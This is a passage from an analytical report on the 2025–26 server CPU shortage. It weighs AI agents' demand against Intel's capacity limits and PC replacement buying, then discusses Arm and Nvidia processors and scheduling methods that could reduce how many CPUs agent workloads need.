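| Total | 14.4 million | 16.6 million | 2.2 million |

AI servers account for about 36% of the increase, so head nodes can't explain most of it unless AI servers use many more CPUs each. Not all head nodes use Intel or AMD chips, either, because Nvidia pairs many of its GPUs with its own Arm CPUs. Head nodes may matter more in 2027. DIGITIMES's *Agentic AI重塑AI基礎設施* (2026) forecasts that the number of CPUs in AI servers will grow by 84% that year, to 9.8 million, which implies about 5.3 million in 2026.

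### PC purchases after Windows 10

Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 in October 2025, which led many people to replace their PCs. The business news site Quartz reports that many of them chose cheap machines with older Intel chips. According to Tan and Zinsner, Intel estimated that customers bought more than 290 million PCs in 2025 and that the market grew at its fastest rate since 2021.

Those chips are made on the same Intel 7 lines as the older Xeons, so the end of Windows 10 support helps explain why Intel had so little spare capacity when server orders rose. It does not explain why those orders rose or why AMD also ran short.

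### Limits at Intel and TSMC

Intel responded slowly because it had decided not to expand its older lines and then had yield problems on Intel 3. At first, even modest growth in demand would have caused a shortage. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Intel was already turning away orders, though its data-center revenue was only 9% higher than a year earlier.

Quartz reports that TSMC favored AI accelerators and GPUs over CPUs, and that its chairman said it could make only about a third of what its biggest customers wanted. Still, AMD sold roughly a third more server processors in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, so competition for TSMC's wafers limited AMD's growth but didn't stop it.

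By autumn, production limits alone could not explain the shortage. Server CPU shipments in the third quarter were almost 25% higher than a year earlier. That increase would normally have left manufacturers with unsold chips, so demand must have grown even faster.

### Comparing the explanations with what happened

Intel's production problems explain which models ran short first better than demand from agents does. AMD says agents need processors with very high core counts, but the Xeons that Intel rationed in China had at most 64 cores, and PC chips made on the same lines had been short since April 2025. Agents' sandboxes can also run on older Xeons, so agents may have added to the backlog of orders for them, but the shortage started where Intel had the least spare capacity. AMD's customers mostly wanted its newest chips, which would suit both agents and anyone replacing old servers to save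 power.

If agents were the main cause, demand should have grown first and fastest at cloud companies, which host most of the agents that run in data centers. Demand from hyperscalers did surprise Intel in 2025, but by 2026 demand from other businesses was also growing quickly. Hsiao reports that both the large American cloud companies and the brand-name server makers, which sell mainly to other businesses, beat expectations in the first quarter. In the third quarter, AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each more than doubled. But a systems integrator said in October that its corporate customers were not yet building data centers for agents. Some of AMD's corporate growth came from customers who would previously have bought Intel chips, and some probably came from server replacements and ordinary inference.

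The fall in PC demand is strong evidence against the Windows 10 explanation for the continuing shortage. It also suggests that server buyers cared much less than PC buyers about memory prices. According to IDC, server revenue rose 52% in the second quarter and units rose 15.4%, so the average server cost about 32% more than a year earlier. Part of that increase came from buyers choosing more expensive configurations, but they still ordered more machines while households put off buying laptops. Agents could explain this, but so could chatbots or AI training.

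Intel would probably have had a shortage in the winter of 2025–26 even without agents, because its older production lines were already full. That shortage would have been milder, and the fall in PC demand might have ended it by early 2027. AMD had arranged a large increase in supply and still ran short, which is hard to explain without a large new source of demand.

### Estimates of agents' share

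No public estimate seems to divide the CPUs bought in 2026 by use, but MIC's forecast gives a rough upper limit for the servers that run agents' tools. Those servers are among the 1.4 million additional non-AI servers, which make up 64% of the total increase. Some of that growth would have happened anyway. If shipments of non-AI servers had grown by 5.1%, the average annual rate that DIGITIMES forecast for all servers from 2025 to 2030, they would have increased by about 0.54 million. The remaining 0.85 million or so, 39% of all additional servers, includes servers for agents and ordinary chatbots, as well as early purchases and early replacements.

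Some AI servers are also bought for agents, because the models that agents use run on GPUs. If half of the additional AI servers were for agents, the limit would rise to about 57%. Using Hsiao's forecast of faster growth would also raise it. These calculations are based on servers instead of processors, and they leave out orders that suppliers couldn't fill. Even so, the calculations make it unlikely that agents caused nearly all of the growth in 2026.

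Other published figures answer different questions. 许, in *代理AI时代，CPU要和GPU“1:1”？*, reports a Bank of America forecast for 2030 that uses almost the same categories as AMD's:

| Use | Spending on server CPUs in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Traditional servers | about $30 billion |
| Head nodes | about $90 billion |
| Separate servers for agents | about $90 billion |

In the bank's forecast, agent servers make up about 43% of that market, compared with more than half in AMD's. The bank doesn't sell processors, but it recommends AMD's shares. The bank's split can't be applied to 2026 because it depends on several years of growth that haven't happened yet. *Secret Agent CPU, Revisited* (Bajarin, 2026) also models how much agents could add to the market and doesn't measure how much they have added so far.

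ABI Research's *Agentic AI Boom Mints New Winners* puts the "AI-driven" part of Intel's revenue at 60% in the first quarter of 2026. Intel's data-center division brought in only about 38% of the company's revenue that quarter, so the 60% must include products from outside that division and can't be agents' share of server CPU sales.

Cloud companies have the most useful data. They could publish how many CPU cores their sandbox services used in each quarter since mid-2025, and how many cores they added and retired. If a company added 1 million cores and retired 300,000, and its sandboxes used 350,000 more cores than before, agents' tools would account for half of its net growth. These figures would leave out agents that customers run on ordinary rented servers, because those agents look like any other program to the cloud company. AI companies would need to report separately how many CPUs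 they use to train agents and how many they use to run them for customers.

Intel and AMD could help show how much of the shortage AI agents explain by publishing data on cancelled orders. If early buying and duplicate orders made up much of the queue, customers are likely to cancel many orders once waits get shorter, whereas customers who need the processors for agents are likely to accept delivery and keep ordering.

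## Arm processors and software that needs fewer CPUs

Buyers who can't get enough Xeon or EPYC chips can move some work to Arm processors, or get more out of the CPUs they already own. Cloud companies were using Arm chips on a large scale well before the shortage, but most of those chips, like AMD's, need wafers from TSMC. Better scheduling of agents' work is less proven. It has produced large gains in laboratory tests, but these were mostly shorter waits for users.

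### Arm's own chip and Nvidia's Vera

On March 24, 2026, a day before Nikkei's report on the shortage, Arm (2026) announced the AGI CPU, the first finished chip it has sold. Meta helped develop the chip, which has up to 136 cores. Other announced customers include OpenAI, Cloudflare and SAP. In Arm's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, chief executive Rene Haas said that OpenAI and the AI chipmaker Cerebras wanted the chip largely for head nodes, while Meta and Cloudflare wanted it largely for agents and general-purpose servers.

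The AGI CPU came too late to help in 2026. Customers had some initial chips by July, but 羅 (2026), in *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%*, reports that the first commercial deliveries are due between January and March 2027. Arm hopes for up to $2 billion of revenue from the chip by March 2028. At the June conference with AMD, analyst Vivek Arya said that people on the Arm side were talking about average prices of $3,000 to $5,000. At $4,000 each, $2 billion would mean sales of 500,000 chips, or 100,000 a quarter over the five quarters from January 2027. Manufacturers shipped 8.13 million x86 server CPUs in the third quarter of 2026, so Arm's chip would add a little over 1% to the supply.

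Nvidia is already a much bigger supplier. It sold its earlier Grace CPU mainly alongside GPUs, but TechSpot describes Grace's successor, Vera, as a general-purpose data-center CPU. Nvidia's partners offer Vera in ordinary servers with one or two processors. Nvidia delivered the first Vera systems to Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle and SpaceXAI. It also sells a rack for agents' sandboxes, with up to 256 Veras and no GPUs. The table compares that rack with the densest racks announced for Arm's and AMD's chips.

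| Processor | Cores per chip | CPUs per rack | Cores per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 256 | 22,528 |
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | 336 | 45,696 |
| AMD Venice | 256 | 144 | 36,864 |

The table can't show which rack is the best purchase, because the racks may use very different amounts of power and a Vera core may do more work than an Arm or AMD one.

Many Veras will still serve as head nodes. Nvidia's main AI rack connects each Vera to two GPUs, for a total of 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs. AMD's Helios has the equivalent of 18 Venice chips for the same number of GPUs, but more CPU cores per GPU (64 instead of 44). A company that buys Nvidia's rack gets Arm head nodes whether or not it has trouble finding Xeons.

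### The cloud companies' own chips

In Arm's March announcement, Amazon engineer James Hamilton said that Graviton chips provided most of the computing capacity that Amazon's cloud business added in 2025. According to Arm, Amazon plans to install tens of millions of cores of the newest version, Graviton5, for agents. Each Graviton5 chip has 192 cores, so 20 million cores would be about 104,000 chips.

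According to Arm, Google had moved more than 30,000 of its cloud applications, including Gmail and YouTube, to Arm processors by November 2025 and intended to move most of the 100,000 or more it runs. Google also uses its Arm-based Axion CPU as the head node for its latest AI accelerators, a job that x86 chips used to do.

Arm's figures give a rough idea of the total. Its licensees shipped 500 million cores from its Neoverse data-center line in the nine months to July 2026, after taking six years to ship the first billion. If the average processor had 100 cores, that would be about 1.7 million processors a quarter, or a fifth of the number of x86 server CPUs. The true figure could be lower, because some networking chips also use Neoverse cores, or higher, because Nvidia designed Vera's cores itself.

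Without these chips, the cloud companies would have needed many more Xeons and EPYCs. But the companies had been designing and installing their own chips for years, so Intel and AMD had already accounted for them in their forecasts when the shortage began. The chips would have reduced the shortage only if their use had grown more than those forecasts assumed.

### Which agent workloads can move from x86

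Head nodes are the easiest to move to Arm because they run a small set of programs that the AI company or its suppliers control. AMD's Matt Ramsay said that customers choosing a CPU for their accelerators ask which one performs best and don't see the choice as x86 versus Arm.

Many agent tools are also easy to move to Arm. A Python script needs no changes as long as Python and the libraries it uses are available for Arm. All five programs that Raj and colleagues timed ran on Nvidia's Arm-based Grace as well as on an Intel Xeon. This is good evidence that ordinary agent software works on both, although the researchers may have chosen programs that were easy to install.

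Coding agents are harder to move to Arm when they work on a customer's software, because the sandbox has to run whatever the customer runs. If the online shop in the earlier example wrote all its code in Python, an agent can probably test the sales-tax calculation on either type of chip. If the shop also uses a payment library supplied only as x86 machine code, the tests need an x86 processor or translation software. Translation slows the tests and may make them pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's change. A cloud company could send the first kind of task to Arm servers and keep its x86 servers for the second.

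The business systems that agents consult are the hardest to move to Arm. Awad reports in *Announcing Arm AGI CPU* that SAP has successfully run HANA, its large business database, on Graviton. But SAP owns HANA's code and can rebuild it. A bank that bought its accounting software from another company has to wait for that company to rebuild it, and has little reason to risk the move just to avoid a three-month server delay.

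### AMD's case for x86 and Arm's reply

Ramsay gave AMD's investors another reason to expect agents to run on x86. He argued that agents will have access to critical data, and that hyperscalers and businesses have spent a decade testing the security and reliability features of AMD's and Intel's chips. He also said that this was "not an x86 architecture thing". His argument is for established processors over new ones, so it counts against Arm's AGI CPU but not against Graviton, which Amazon has been building with Arm for about a decade.

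The companies also disagree about how to run many agents on one chip. Jean Hu said agents need a lot of cores and simultaneous multithreading, the feature that gives each Venice core two threads. Arm gives each thread its own core. Awad, who runs Arm's cloud AI business, argues that x86 chips slow down under sustained load as their cores compete with one another, and that Arm's higher memory bandwidth avoids this. Arm estimates that a rack of its chips can do more than twice the work of a rack of the latest x86 chips, but it published that internal estimate four months before AMD launched Venice.

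The measurements described earlier somewhat favor AMD. Sandbox CPUs were mostly idle in the tests by Park and colleagues, so two agents can often share a core without slowing each other much. Adiletta and colleagues found that memory speed made almost no difference to agents' command-line tasks. However, they tested at most eight agents on a desktop chip, and a full server might behave differently. Haas himself told investors that more cores are better for agents, and the largest Venice has almost twice as many cores as the AGI CPU.

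### Why Arm chips relieve only part of the shortage

TSMC makes the AGI CPU on the same 3-nanometer process as AMD's largest Turin chips, so more wafers for Arm can mean fewer EPYCs. In that case, total computing capacity rises only if Arm's design gets more work out of each wafer than AMD's does.

By July, customers wanted more than $2 billion of AGI CPUs, but Arm had secured manufacturing capacity for $1 billion. When Arya asked why Arm couldn't find another $1 billion, Haas said that many companies were struggling to secure even an extra $50 million of supply, and he listed memory, test equipment and substrates as well as wafers. *Arm faces capacity squeeze as CPU demand tops US$2 billion* (Wang, 2026) points out that selling its own processors had put Arm in direct competition for wafers and memory. Arm's finance chief, Jason Child, said in July that supply would stay tight through 2027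 and expand considerably in 2028 and 2029. 羅 reports that Arm had found more supply by November.

A switch to Arm helps most when it replaces an Intel chip, because it frees capacity at Intel's factories for another customer. However, it adds to demand for TSMC's factories. Weak phone sales could free a little capacity there, because many expensive phone processors use TSMC's advanced process nodes. Higher memory prices have hurt phone sales as well as PC sales.

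### COMB: overlapping CPU and GPU work

Scheduling software can help sooner than a new chip, which takes a factory six to nine months to make. GPUs work best on many requests at once, but CPUs slow down when too many tools run together. Raj and colleagues tested two methods that address this problem.

In one test, a web agent summarized pages on the CPU and then called a model on the GPU. Doubling the number of simultaneous requests from 64 to 128 made each summary take about twice as long, so the server finished hardly any more requests per second. But the H200 GPU's throughput was still rising at 512 requests. An operator who sets the limit on simultaneous requests to suit the GPU therefore overloads the CPU and leaves the GPU waiting for it.

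The first method, CPU-Aware Overlapped Micro-Batching (COMB), finds the batch size beyond which the CPU gains little, usually one or two requests per core, and splits any larger batch into pieces of that size. The CPU runs the tools for the first piece, then starts on the tools for the next while the GPU runs the model for the first.

Suppose 64 requests need 20 seconds on the CPU and then 10 seconds on the GPU, and 128 requests need twice as long on each:

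| Method | First 64 requests finish after | Other 64 finish after |
|---|---|---|
| One batch of 128 | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Two batches of 64, one after the other | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Two batches of 64, overlapped | 30 seconds | 50 seconds |

Splitting the batch helps half of the users, and overlapping the pieces helps the other half.

In the tests, COMB cut the web agent's median latency (the time by which half of the requests had finished) by a factor of up to 1.7. The slower requests didn't benefit as they do in the example. On the machine with the H200, splitting the batch added about 16% to the time by which 90% of requests had finished, and overlapping the pieces reduced that increase to about 11%. With only 16 CPU cores, half of the requests had finished after 26 seconds when the researchers only split the batch, but after 40 seconds when they also overlapped the pieces.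 A company that is short of CPUs would therefore gain the least from the overlap.

A shorter median wait doesn't mean more finished work, so none of this shows that the company could buy fewer CPUs. A more relevant test used a steady stream of requests, and the only change was limiting the server to 64 requests at a time instead of 256. At 13 new requests a second, the server completed 1.7 times as many as with the higher limit. At that rate, a company could handle the same traffic with 41% fewer servers.

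However, the limit of 256 suited only the GPU and gave the CPU about three times as much work as it could do. Limits of 82 and 96 produced about the same throughput as 64. An operator who had already chosen a sensible limit would have gained little.

### MAS: protecting the less common requests

The second method, Mixed Agentic Scheduling (MAS), is for servers that handle both agents with heavy tools and ordinary questions that need only the model. If three-quarters of the requests need tools and the server takes all requests in order of arrival, the ones that need tools can fill every available place. An ordinary question then has to wait, even though the GPU could answer it at once.

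MAS reserves places for each type of request. In the main tests, the server could work on 224 requests at a time. It had 64 places for requests with heavy tools, 128 for requests that needed only the model, and 32 that either type could use. A new request takes a place reserved for its type, or a shared place if those are full. If the shared places are also full, it waits.

When only a quarter of the requests were simple questions, MAS cut their median latency by a factor of up to 2.37 on the machine with the Xeon, and the requests with tools took about as long as before. MAS also cut the median latency of requests with tools by a factor of 2.09 on the H200 machine at the busiest setting, when only a quarter of the requests needed tools.

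The largest gain came on the 16-core server, where simple questions finished up to 10.1 times sooner. However, the server completed at most 6% more requests per second than before. MAS is a good way to stop one group of customers from delaying another, but the 6% increase is a better guide than the speedup to how many processors it could save.

### Matching cores to tasks

Choi and colleagues tried an even simpler rule in September 2026: never run more tools at once than there are cores. Document-retrieval agents ran 3.23 times as fast on average, but coding agents took 2.76 times as long. A search keeps a core busy throughout, so running more searches than cores only makes them compete. A coding agent's command may spend part of its time waiting for the disk, and under this rule the core sat idle during that wait while other commands were queued.

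They also divided a fixed number of cores among three types of agent according to how much each benefited from them:

| Type of agent | Equal division of 6 cores | Division by task |
|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | 2 | 3 |
| Coding | 2 | 2 |
| Web search | 2 | 1 |

This, together with the limit on simultaneous searches, cut the average latency by 32%. Retrieval became 5.4 times faster, but web search took 28% longer. With 12 cores, the average fell by 23% and web search barely slowed down. Because retrieval got both an extra core and the limit, the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

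These comparisons kept the number of cores the same, so they don't show how few cores a buyer would need to match the original speed. But web-search agents lost little performance when they had fewer cores, so a company that reserves the same number for every agent is probably buying some it doesn't need.

### Fewer CPUs, or more agents

The number of cores a company has to buy depends on the work and on how fully it can use each core:

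cores to buy = requests per second × CPU-seconds per request ÷ average share of time each core is busy

If a company receives 1,000 requests a second and each uses two CPU-seconds, 2,000 cores are busy on average. If it can keep its cores busy only 40% of the time without long delays, it needs 5,000 cores. If better scheduling raises that to 60%, it needs about 3,330, a third fewer. Because latency isn't part of this calculation, a scheduler that shortens waits saves processors only if the company then loads its servers more heavily, or if the scheduler also reduces the CPU time wasted on switching between tools.

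A company that now reserves cores for idle agents could plausibly save a third, but that estimate is much too optimistic for a company that already shares them. None of the tests ran on a commercial service with thousands of servers, so they can't show what an average cloud company would save.

Cheaper agent runs could also lead customers to run more agents. If a company cut the CPU time it pays for per run by 30%, its total CPU time would still rise if the number of runs grew by more than 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). If Li and colleagues' cost estimates are right, cutting the sandbox cost by 30% would make a run about 5% cheaper with GPT-6 Sol and 22% cheaper with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model for which sandboxes make up much more of the cost. A 22% discount might produce 43% more runs, but a 5% discount seems very unlikely to.

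Cheaper models are more likely to increase total CPU use, because they lower the price of an agent run without reducing the work its tools do. While processors are scarce, a cloud company that frees some cores will probably rent them to waiting customers. More agents would then run on the same servers, and the company would not change its next CPU order.
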